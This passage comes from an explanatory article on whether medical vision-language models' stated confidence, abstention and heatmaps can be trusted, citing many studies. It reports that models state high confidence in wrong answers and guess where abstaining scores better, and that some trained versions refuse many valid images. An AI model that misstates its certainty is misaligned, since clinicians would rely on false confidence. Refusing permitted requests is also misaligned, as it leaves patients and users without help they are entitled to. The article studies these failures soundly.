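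Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, though. As long as a is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. In the example, it is still 0.58.

Qwen3-VL-32B is an extreme case. On the yes-or-no questions in SLAKE, one of the three sets, it gave the same answer to a question essentially every time, so its confidence was always 100%, but it was right only 80.3% of the time. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.197 to 0.000 by changing every confidence figure to about 80%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.500. Reporting only the ECE would make this result look perfect, even though the corrected confidence is about the same for every patient and can't help identify which answers are wrong.

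### Adding information about the image

To improve discrimination, the correction needs information that the original confidence figure lacks. Byun and colleagues used signs of hallucination, meaning that an answer is not based on what the image shows. They asked each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and computed a hallucination score h from how the answers varied. Then they added it to the formula:

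corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × c + b × h + d))

For Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions, the fitted values were about a = 3.34, b = −0.94 and d = −2.37. An answer with an original confidence of 95% and a hallucination score of 1 gets a corrected confidence of 47%. An answer with an original confidence of 80% and a score of 0 gets 57%, so it now ranks above the first. Such changes in ranking raised the model's AUROC on open questions from 0.643 to 0.750.

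Across all eight models, the AUROC rose by 0.053 on average. The gain was 0.073 on open questions, but results were inconsistent on yes-or-no questions, where the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" was a better signal than the hallucination score. Using that difference raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC to 0.789. These gains are useful, but at an AUROC of 0.75, a wrong answer still ranks above a right one in about a quarter of pairs.

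Verbalized confidence may hardly depend on the image. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two small medical models by rewarding right answers. Afterwards, the models stated close to maximum confidence in nearly every answer. The researchers then replaced images with other real ones that required a different answer to the same question, and looked at the cases where a model went from right to wrong. They scored how often its confidence fell, where 1 means always and 0.5 means no overall tendency. Verbalized confidence scored 0.52 for one model and 0.50 for the other. This fits the finding by Lotfinia and colleagues that models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray.

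Xie and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these predicted whether an answer was right much better than verbalized confidence did. On new questions from the same dataset, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for verbalized confidence. They also scored 0.78 and 0.82 on the image-swap test. A hospital can't use this method with a commercial model unless the developer gives it access to the activations.

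Developers can also train the model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) created four versions of each training question by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. They had the model answer each version ten times and trained it to state a confidence close to the share of those answers that were correct. If blacking out the image lowered its accuracy by 40 percentage points, its confidence was supposed to fall by 40 points too.

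The results for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, show that ECE and AUROC can rank methods differently. On the dataset used for training, a rival method that combines the answers to several prompts had a better ECE than the new method (0.050 versus 0.184) but a much worse AUROC (0.693 versus 0.926). Senoglu and colleagues explain that the rival's confidence scores clustered around the model's average accuracy, which keeps ECE low without separating right answers from wrong ones. For most high-stakes uses, the new method would be the better starting point, because Platt scaling could probably reduce its ECE but could not raise the rival's AUROC.

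### Commercial reasoning models

Some newer commercial models are much better calibrated. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured verbalized confidence on several sets of questions about images and videos. On MMMU-Pro, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.174 for o4-mini, 0.245 for o1 and 0.321 for GPT-4.1. o3 was also 9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1, but that explains only part of its lower ECE.

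Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to visual reasoning, the ability of o3 and o4-mini to use images within their chains of thought. They may be right, but these were the only two models in the study with that ability. Both were also from OpenAI and among the newest tested, so something else about their training could be responsible. And o4-mini was still poorly calibrated on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, where its ECE was 0.327.

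The study also compared models' calibration when the same information was presented as an image or as text. Most models were worse calibrated with images. GPT-4.1, for example, had an ECE of 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. One likely reason is that models make more mistakes with images but don't lower their confidence enough to match. o3 was an exception, with an ECE of 0.037 for images and 0.081 for text. Good calibration on text is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will match its accuracy when it interprets an X-ray.

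Xuan and colleagues improved calibration by prompting the model to first state how confident it is in its interpretation of the image. Byun and colleagues didn't test this prompt, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

For medical images, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared several measures of confidence on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases. They ran each case 20 times. The table gives the AUROC first and the ECE second for three of the measures:

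| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Verbalized confidence, first answer | Share of the 20 runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.36 |

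Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but the confidence it stated with its first answer was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among its repeated answers was much more informative. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, stated confidence was slightly more informative than agreement. Someone choosing a measure of confidence therefore has to test it on the particular model, and can't assume that the most accurate model also gives the most useful confidence.

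The combined score multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence those runs stated. If 12 of 20 runs chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. Han and colleagues found that this score had the lowest or nearly the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model. But multiplying two fractions below 1 gives a number lower than either, which reduces the ECE of almost any overconfident model, even if combining them adds no information.

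This doesn't explain the gains in AUROC, but those are small and uncertain. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% confidence interval was 0.73 to 0.92 for the combined score and 0.68 to 0.90 for agreement alone. Han and colleagues also devised the score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

Repeated answers also take time. GPT-5 needed 71 seconds on average to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times, which is too long to wait when a doctor suspects a collapsed lung. About ten runs were enough for stable results, and running them simultaneously would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation required.

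### Why a correction needs local cases and expires

A correction that works on one set of patients can fail on another even if the model behaves as before. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and for 10% of those without one. In a test where half the patients have a collapsed lung, 90% of its "yes" answers are right, so a stated confidence of 90% is calibrated. In an emergency department where only 1 patient in 20 has one, 1,000 patients would produce 45 correct "yes" answers and 95 false alarms, so only 32% of the "yes" answers would be right. Test sets often contain far more disease than a hospital sees. In the wrist study, for example, Haupt and colleagues chose the cases so that half the children had a fracture.

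New scanners, clinics and patient groups can also change how the model behaves. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, measured this for image classifiers built on models that match pictures with text. These classifiers choose from a list of labels and don't write answers, so the exact figures may not apply to VLMs. The researchers adapted each one with a few labeled images per category and then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Some of the average results, without any added calibration method, were:

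| Classifier and type of image | Accuracy, familiar → new data | ECE, familiar → new data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, photographs of the retina | 67.9% → 52.3% | 0.044 → 0.151 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, photographs of the retina | 69.2% → 32.9% | 0.044 → 0.337 |
| PLIP, tissue slides | 85.4% → 52.8% | 0.070 → 0.186 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-rays | 73.6% → 74.6% | 0.078 → 0.090 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-rays | 65.8% → 79.2% | 0.240 → 0.290 |

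Calibration usually worsened when accuracy did, but MedCLIP's calibration worsened even though its accuracy improved. So a hospital can't assume that a model's confidence figures are still reliable just because its accuracy hasn't fallen.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also ranked seven approaches to calibration on familiar data and checked whether the ranking carried over to new data. It did not carry over to a statistically significant degree in any of 30 tests. With only seven approaches, each test could detect only a strong relationship, so the average correlation of −0.06 is more informative. It suggests that the best approach on one dataset is no more likely than the others to be the best on the next.

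Methods that learn from labeled cases can also lose much of their discrimination on new datasets. The classifiers that Xie and colleagues trained on internal activations fell from an AUROC of about 0.95 to an average of about 0.65 on six other medical datasets. The trained version of MedGemma fell from 0.926 to 0.640 on one new dataset and to 0.514 on a much harder one, where no method did meaningfully better than chance.

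More encouragingly, Byun and colleagues fitted their correction with hallucination scores on one of three datasets, tested it on the others, and found that the choice of dataset made relatively little difference. But all three are public collections of short questions about radiology images, and they probably resemble each other more than the cases in a particular emergency department. A correction fitted on other data may still be better than none, but a department would have to test it on its own cases to know whether it works there.

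A new version of the model can make the correction obsolete too. The formulas that Byun and colleagues fitted to verbalized confidence on open questions differ greatly even within one model family. With a hallucination score of 0, a stated confidence of 80% is corrected to about 78% for InternVL3-2B and about 45% for InternVL3-8B. If a hospital switched from the smaller model to the larger one and kept the old formula, it would display 78% for answers that are right less than half the time. A new prompt can have a similar effect, as the opposite results for the three-guess prompt suggest. The hospital therefore has to refit the formula after such changes and check it regularly on recent cases, since the patients or equipment may change without anyone noticing.

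Fitting the formula takes few labeled examples. Byun and colleagues found that 10 to 25 gave most of the benefit and that results were stable with 100 to 200. Checking a high confidence figure takes more examples. If 40 of 200 local answers have a corrected confidence of 90% and 36 of those 40 are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is still roughly 77% to 96%. If only 1 patient in 20 has a collapsed lung, 200 ordinary cases would include about ten collapsed lungs, too few to show how confident the model is when it misses one.

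## Knowing when not to answer

A doctor who knows that, at a given confidence level, a model's answers are right 95% of the time still has to decide whether 95% is enough. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and on what happens if the model declines to answer and someone else takes the case.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

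p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 99% when the harm is 99 times the benefit.

Here p is the real chance of being right, not the stated confidence. In the earlier example, answers stated at 95% confidence were right only 70% of the time. If c = 9, a hospital that accepted those answers would lose an average of 2 points per answer (0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2).

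One question can also need two confidence thresholds. If a false alarm about a collapsed lung carries a 1-point penalty and a missed collapse carries a 19-point penalty, the doctor should accept the model's "yes" when its confidence is above 50%, but its "no" only when its confidence is above 95%.

### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

An ordinary benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the penalty c and the threshold are both 0. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 five-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 points. If it guesses, it gets about 8 more right and scores about 68, so it ranks higher. With c = 9, guessing would score about 68 − 9 × 32, or −220, while abstaining would still score 60.

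*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, which also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the instructions and penalize mistakes to match. By the formula above, the penalty should be t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% it should be 3, though the paper prints 2.) They would add these targets to the main benchmarks developers already use, because a separate test of honesty would leave the reward for guessing on the others. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between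 problems and users.

A small penalty for wrong answers gives a model little reason to abstain. Spain's national exam for doctors seeking specialty training gives 3 points for a right answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one, so c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) scored four open models on 1,552 questions from eight years of this exam. The three larger models would have ranked high enough to choose almost any specialty. The researchers then estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's record in the other years and had the model abstain when that chance was below 25%. No model abstained in any year, and even the tenth of answers that a model was least sure of were right 29% to 47% of the time. If c were 9 and a right answer earned 1 point, an answer with a 40% chance of being right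 would lose 5 points on average, so the models would have had good reason to abstain.

The study also compared MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general model that Google adapted to make it. MedGemma was somewhat less overconfident but 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Medical training had not made its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was no better at picking which questions to leave to a person.

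### Coverage and selective risk

When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence required to answer lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

The earlier model answered 200 questions, 100 at 95% confidence (70 right) and 100 at 60% (55 right). If it answers every question, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 37.5%. If it answers only at 95% confidence, its coverage falls to 50% and its selective risk to 30%. No threshold gets the risk below 30%, so with c = 9 the best policy is never to use the model for these questions. A model with the same overall accuracy but better discrimination could safely answer some of them.

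### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has built a test of this kind for radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which uses 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases. Three further runs at a high reasoning setting averaged 57%.

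The instructions for this version told models to give one diagnosis and no "uncertainty statements". The scores therefore don't show whether a model could have recognized the cases it was going to get wrong.

The radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, has 200 cases and allows "I don't know" as an answer. Models that answer must rate their confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', but not the highest score, so part of the difference in scores must come from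 when models answered and how confident they were. The lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open and medical models tried nearly every case and were frequently wrong.

The scoring punishes bluffing, but it may not reward honest confidence. If gain and loss are equal at every level, an answer at a level worth s points has an expected score of:

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

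Each confidence level gains a set number of points if the answer is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. When a reader is more than 50% likely to be right, claiming full confidence therefore gives the highest expected score. Below 50%, the best choice is "I don't know". The levels in between are never best. If full confidence is worth 10 points and a middle level is worth 5, a radiologist who is 60% sure would expect 2 points from claiming full confidence but only 1 from honestly choosing the middle level. The scheme may therefore underrate careful readers.

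It also sets c at 1, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, which is lenient for medicine. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 69% right would score 760, slightly more than the best model did, without any ability to recognize its mistakes. The total is a reasonable way to compare models when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm would need to see how often each model is right at each confidence level.

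Other scoring rules do favour stating the true probability of being right, p. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals p. At p = 0.7, for example, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, an answer with confidence p earns p² on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing, even though it is perfectly calibrated, so the model has no incentive to give one. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a clinical model with a different rule, a betting game in which the best strategy is also to state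 the true probability.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so by luck. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labeled cases to give a guarantee about future ones. The basic version gives a set of possible answers in place of a single one. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

1. Collect labeled cases that played no part in training the model, say 99 of them.
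2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible answer and keep all those at or below the cutoff.

The set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, because the new patient's score for that answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old scores, and 90 of those places are at or below the cutoff. This guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

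The guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new patient could equally well have been any of the 99. The changes that spoil a calibration correction, such as a new scanner, also break this assumption, and the guarantee then lapses without warning.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can mask poor results for one group, just as overall accuracy can. If the sets contained the right answer for 96% of the 900 fixed-machine X-rays in the earlier example but only 36% of the 100 portable ones, the overall rate would be 90% and the guarantee would still hold.

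If a hospital accepts an answer only when the set contains just one, and hands over the case otherwise, the accepted answers can be wrong more often than the sets' overall error rate. On a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers always contains the correct one. If the sets are allowed to miss the correct answer for 100 of 1,000 patients, and half of the patients get a set with both answers, all 100 errors can fall on the other 500. In that case, 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. To limit the errors among accepted answers, the hospital needs a method that controls selective risk directly.

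### How many local cases a guarantee takes

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) evaluates such a method, called Learn-then-Test. It tries 100 confidence thresholds on labeled cases, calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate of the answers above each one, and picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within a chosen tolerance. With 95% probability, the error rate of accepted answers to future questions will also be within the tolerance, if those questions are exchangeable with the labeled cases. The researchers tested the method on five open VLMs, with nine confidence measures and three sets of medical image questions.

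The caution was necessary. When the threshold was just the most permissive one with an observed error rate of at most 20%, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With Learn-then-Test, this happened in 1 of 210 cases, where the error rate was 20.3%.

The drawback is low coverage. With 1,000 labeled questions from SLAKE and a 20% error tolerance, the best model could answer 70% of new questions without review, and the worst could answer none. On PathVQA, the best result was 31%, with 2,500 labeled questions. At a 10% tolerance, the best result was 27% of SLAKE questions. At 5%, the method certified no threshold in any of 462 tests. One reason is that it tries 100 thresholds and so needs strong evidence for each. Certifying one at a 5% error rate would take at least 149 accepted answers with no mistakes.

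The results also depended on whether the researchers used all the labeled questions to set the threshold, or used half to retrain the classifier that estimates confidence and the other half to set the threshold. With 500 SLAKE questions, using all of them for the threshold let Qwen3-VL-8B answer 49% of new questions, while splitting them let it answer only 5%. With 1,000 questions, InternVL3.5-14B answered more new questions with the split (70% against 31%). A hospital can try both methods on the same labeled questions.

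These figures may be too optimistic for a hospital because SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and the same images appeared in the labeled and the new questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also changed the calculation to cover new images. With a single threshold for all five models, this reduced coverage from 38% to 31% for one retrained method, and from 7% to zero without retraining. But stronger models than these five should be able to answer more questions at the same tolerance.

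A certified threshold doesn't mean that the model used the image. On SLAKE, a simple classifier given only the question and its category predicted which answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the best confidence measure trained on ordinary photographs. The classifier had presumably learned which kinds of question are easy.

### Models that detect missing evidence and answer anyway

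A model should decline to answer when the image doesn't contain the answer, regardless of its past accuracy. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In some pairs, the first video shows a ball landing and the second stops before it lands. In others, a wall hides the outcome. In the rest, the video stays the same but the question becomes unanswerable, for example because it asks about a ball of a color that isn't there.

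Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable questions by the difference between two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × (abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

If the difference is negative, the score is zero. A model that always or never abstains also scores zero. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It got 63% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5 at its medium setting abstained on only 9% of those.

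Models were much better at spotting questions with false premises than at noticing missing visual evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 55% of the false-premise questions in the unpredictable scenes, such as tumbling dice, but only 6.5% of the questions about videos that stopped too early. Missing evidence is the more common problem in radiology, because a doctor's question usually makes sense even when the scan misses the relevant part of the body.

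Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient helped a great deal. GPT-5 abstained on 57% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and on only 1.9% of answerable ones, up from 0.4%. The best score rose to 0.568. But the same instruction made Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, decline 26% of the answerable questions, up from 3%.

The improvement suggests that many models already had some sign that a question was unanswerable, and Pramono and colleagues found one inside three open models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell answerable cases from unanswerable ones, then tested them on a different kind of case. A classifier trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for hidden outcomes recognized false-premise questions with an AUROC of 0.91. The videos in the second test were complete, so it can't have relied on detecting a wall. Other combinations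 scored lower, down to 0.57, and the researchers picked the best layer of the model for each test, which inflates the results. The classifiers did about equally well on cases where the model had confidently answered an unanswerable question.

Artificially adding this signal while Qwen3-VL-8B was writing raised its abstention rate on answerable questions from 11% to 54% with the instruction that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% without that instruction. So the signal can make this model abstain, but apparently only if the prompt permits it. In the other two models, the prompt made less difference or none.

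### Training a model to decline

A prompt is easy to change or forget, so developers may prefer to train the model itself to decline. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training never teaches a model to decline, because every training question comes with the right image. Their method, TIDE, first trains the projector to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question with four different images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer only when it has the right image and to decline otherwise.

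They trained ten open models this way, some of them more than once. Mirage rates on missing or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining problem is:

| Image supplied | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
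| Right image | Refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The third row is the most worrying for a hospital, where a mix-up is likely to involve another patient's X-ray of the same body part. Better training could only partly solve this. A model can use any chest X-ray to answer a question about a collapsed lung, and the image may not show that it belongs to someone else, so the hospital's software has to check the patient's identity.

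The mirage rate depended on the training examples. Further training on right images alone raised it from 45% to 96%. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 92% on wrong ones. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't work either, with a rate of 77%. A model evidently needs training examples of the particular failure it should catch. TIDE also doesn't directly address valid images that the model is likely to misread, so those still need a confidence threshold.

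### The cost of abstaining too often

The extra refusals in the last row of the table can outweigh the benefit. If 1 in 1,000 images arrives black, the trained Qwen model would prevent less than one invented answer per 1,000 requests but refuse about 120 more valid images. Blocking empty images in the hospital's software would avoid those refusals.

Despite those refusals, the model's accuracy on valid images didn't fall on average. Either it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, or the training improved its other answers. But results varied greatly between training runs. One version of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of only 3% but refused 44% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can adjust the balance between refusals and mirages after training. Ahmed and colleagues cut one Qwen model's refusals from 29% to 10% by making refusal slightly less likely,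 and its mirage rate was then 10%.

The threshold formula can include the cost of handing over a case. If abstaining costs h points instead of 0, answering is better when:

p > (c − h) / (1 + c)

With c = 9, if a radiologist is about to look at the X-ray anyway, h is close to 0 and the threshold is about 90%. For a blind person who would have to wait an hour for help, h might be 2, which would lower the threshold to 70%. The same model can therefore abstain too often for one user and answer too often for another.

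Abstentions may also fall mostly on one group. If the model in the portable X-ray example had confidence figures that matched its accuracy on each machine, a 90% threshold would accept the 900 fixed-machine X-rays and hand the 100 portable ones to a radiologist, giving 90% coverage and a 4% selective risk. That is a good result if a radiologist is available, but if nobody is on duty at night, the patients too ill to move will wait the longest.

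## Heatmaps tested against what changes the answer

When a system answers instead of abstaining, it may also show a heatmap. In the collapsed-lung example, the heatmap marks the top of the right lung. A doctor who sees the edge of the lung there will naturally assume that the model responded to it too. Researchers can test that assumption by checking which parts of the X-ray change the answer when hidden.

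### How software makes a heatmap

Most heatmaps come from one of these methods:

- Attention: software averages each image patch's attention weights over several layers of the network and colors the patches with the highest values. This takes almost no extra time because the model computes the weights anyway.
- Gradients: software calculates how much the answer's score would change if each part of the input, or of the model's internal picture of it, changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, does this for a late layer of the network, so its maps are coarse.
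- Occlusion: software hides part of the image, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. This is slow, but it measures an effect directly.

A heatmap can mark the disease but miss what drove the answer, or the reverse. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a paper on software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, experts graded 116 heatmaps and found 54.3% acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease completely, mostly because they marked hardware such as pacemaker leads. Those heatmaps are useless for finding the disease, but if the software really did respond to the hardware, they correctly showed that it was using a shortcut. A heatmap that marked a collapsed lung when the answer actually came from the chest drain would be more dangerous, because it would hide the shortcut.

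### Earlier tests on classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers and making the heatmap again. This erases everything the model learned, so a heatmap that depended on its training should change completely. Some barely change, which means they can't be explaining what the model learned.

A heatmap can pass this randomization test and still be inaccurate. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied the test to two chest X-ray classifiers, and the Grad-CAM maps before and after randomization were essentially unrelated, as they should be. But on 520 findings, the map's hottest point was inside the radiologists' outline only 57.5% of the time for one classifier and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark a single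 point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues found a similar gap in 2022, when they compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. According to Harvard Catalyst, the heatmaps consistently did worse, and some clinical practices were already using them for quality assurance.

### Do VLM heatmaps mark the disease?

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether VLM heatmaps mark the disease and whether they mark the parts of the image that cause the answer. They tested the original MedGemma with 4 billion parameters and two versions that they had trained further to answer reworded questions consistently. They also tested LLaVA-Rad, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent, a VLM that specializes in chest X-rays. They used two conventional X-ray classifiers as controls to check that a good heatmap would pass the tests.

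They started with 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Some attention will fall inside any box by chance, so they also measured coverage after shifting the box, moving it far away or giving it a random size. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 3.7% for the true boxes, 4.2% for the shifted ones, 5.2% for the distant ones and 4.8% for the randomly sized ones. The model's attention was therefore no more concentrated on the disease than on arbitrary parts of the image.

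Next, they took 643 samples from CheXlocalize, where radiologists had outlined each finding exactly, and measured how much of a heatmap's total weight was inside the outline. The best VLM heatmap had 21.4% inside, but an outline may cover only a small part of an X-ray. A shuffled control had about 15% inside, so the best heatmap did somewhat better than chance.

The controls also make this result less clear than the paper suggests. The classifier DenseNet121 had only 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outline. Its hottest point was inside 37.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the best VLM heatmaps. Sadanandan and Behzadan say the classifiers passed because they beat the shuffled controls by a statistically significant margin. But a MedGemma heatmap also beat the controls on at least one measure for 8 of the 10 conditions. The CheXlocalize test therefore doesn't show that VLM heatmaps are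 much worse than those of classifiers.

### Hiding one patch at a time

To find out what drove an answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and hid each of the 256 in turn. For every patch, they calculated a causal score:

causal score = margin with the full image − margin with the patch hidden

The margin is the model's score for its answer minus its score for the alternative. Suppose MedGemma scores "yes" at 3.0 and "no" at 1.0, a margin of 2.0. Software then fills one patch at the edge of the right lung with gray and runs the model again on the same question. "Yes" now scores 2.2 and "no" scores 1.7, so the margin is 0.5. The patch's causal score is the drop in the margin, 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If hiding a patch in the shoulder raised the margin to 2.1, that patch would score −0.1, because the model favors its answer more strongly without it.

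After 256 runs, every patch has a causal score that can be compared with its attention. Four patches are enough to show the calculation:

| Patch | Attention | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lung | 1% | 1.5 |
| Heart | 2% | 0.4 |
| Shoulder | 4% | −0.1 |
| Corner of the image | 6% | 0.0 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is −0.8, because the patches with the most attention affect the answer least. A doctor would see a bright corner and a dark lung edge on this heatmap, although the answer depended on the edge.

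The real correlations on PadChest were much weaker, but most were negative. The table also gives the share of attention and of causal importance inside the radiologists' boxes:

| Model | Correlation | Attention in the box | Causal importance in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
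| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals for these correlations all exclude zero. Only LLaVA-Rad's correlation is positive, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding patches therefore had almost no effect on its answers, so the positive correlation is no reason to trust its heatmaps.

The heatmaps were misleading in different directions. MedGemma's answers depended on the diseased area more than its attention suggested, while Qwen3-VL's attention was on that area far more than its answers depended on it. A doctor would thus have too little confidence in one model's use of the disease and too much in the other's. (The comparison is rough, because Qwen3-VL's grid had only 64 larger patches.)

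The version of MedGemma with all its layers retrained changed its answers least often when questions were reworded, but it also had the most negative correlation. A low flip rate is therefore not evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

Other ways of making the heatmap didn't help. Integrated gradients, a method with a stronger mathematical basis, had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 when Sadanandan and Behzadan considered only the size of each change, not its direction. But on 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, MedGemma's attention had a slightly positive correlation of 0.05 to 0.06. The safest conclusion is that attention is a very weak indicator of which regions matter. Reversing the colors wouldn't fix these heatmaps, because the correlation isn't consistently negative.

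CheXagent doesn't make the necessary attention weights available, so the researchers hid the whole box around the disease and compared the effect with hiding a random area of the same size. The two effects didn't clearly differ on PadChest, but on VinDr-CXR, hiding the disease had a much larger effect. A model can evidently depend on the right region in one hospital's X-rays but not in another's.

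A model can also attend to the right place and misread what is there, so its attention can look much the same for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compared attention maps for pairs of scans where a model answered the same question correctly from one scan and wrongly from the other. On brain and breast MRI, the similarity between the two maps averaged 0.69 to 0.74, where 1 means identical maps.

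### Heatmaps compared with average anatomy

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used a tougher comparison than random boxes. It averaged data to build templates that mark where each abnormality usually appears. A template is the same for every patient, but it can overlap well with a radiologist's box because some abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart, are nearly always in the same place.

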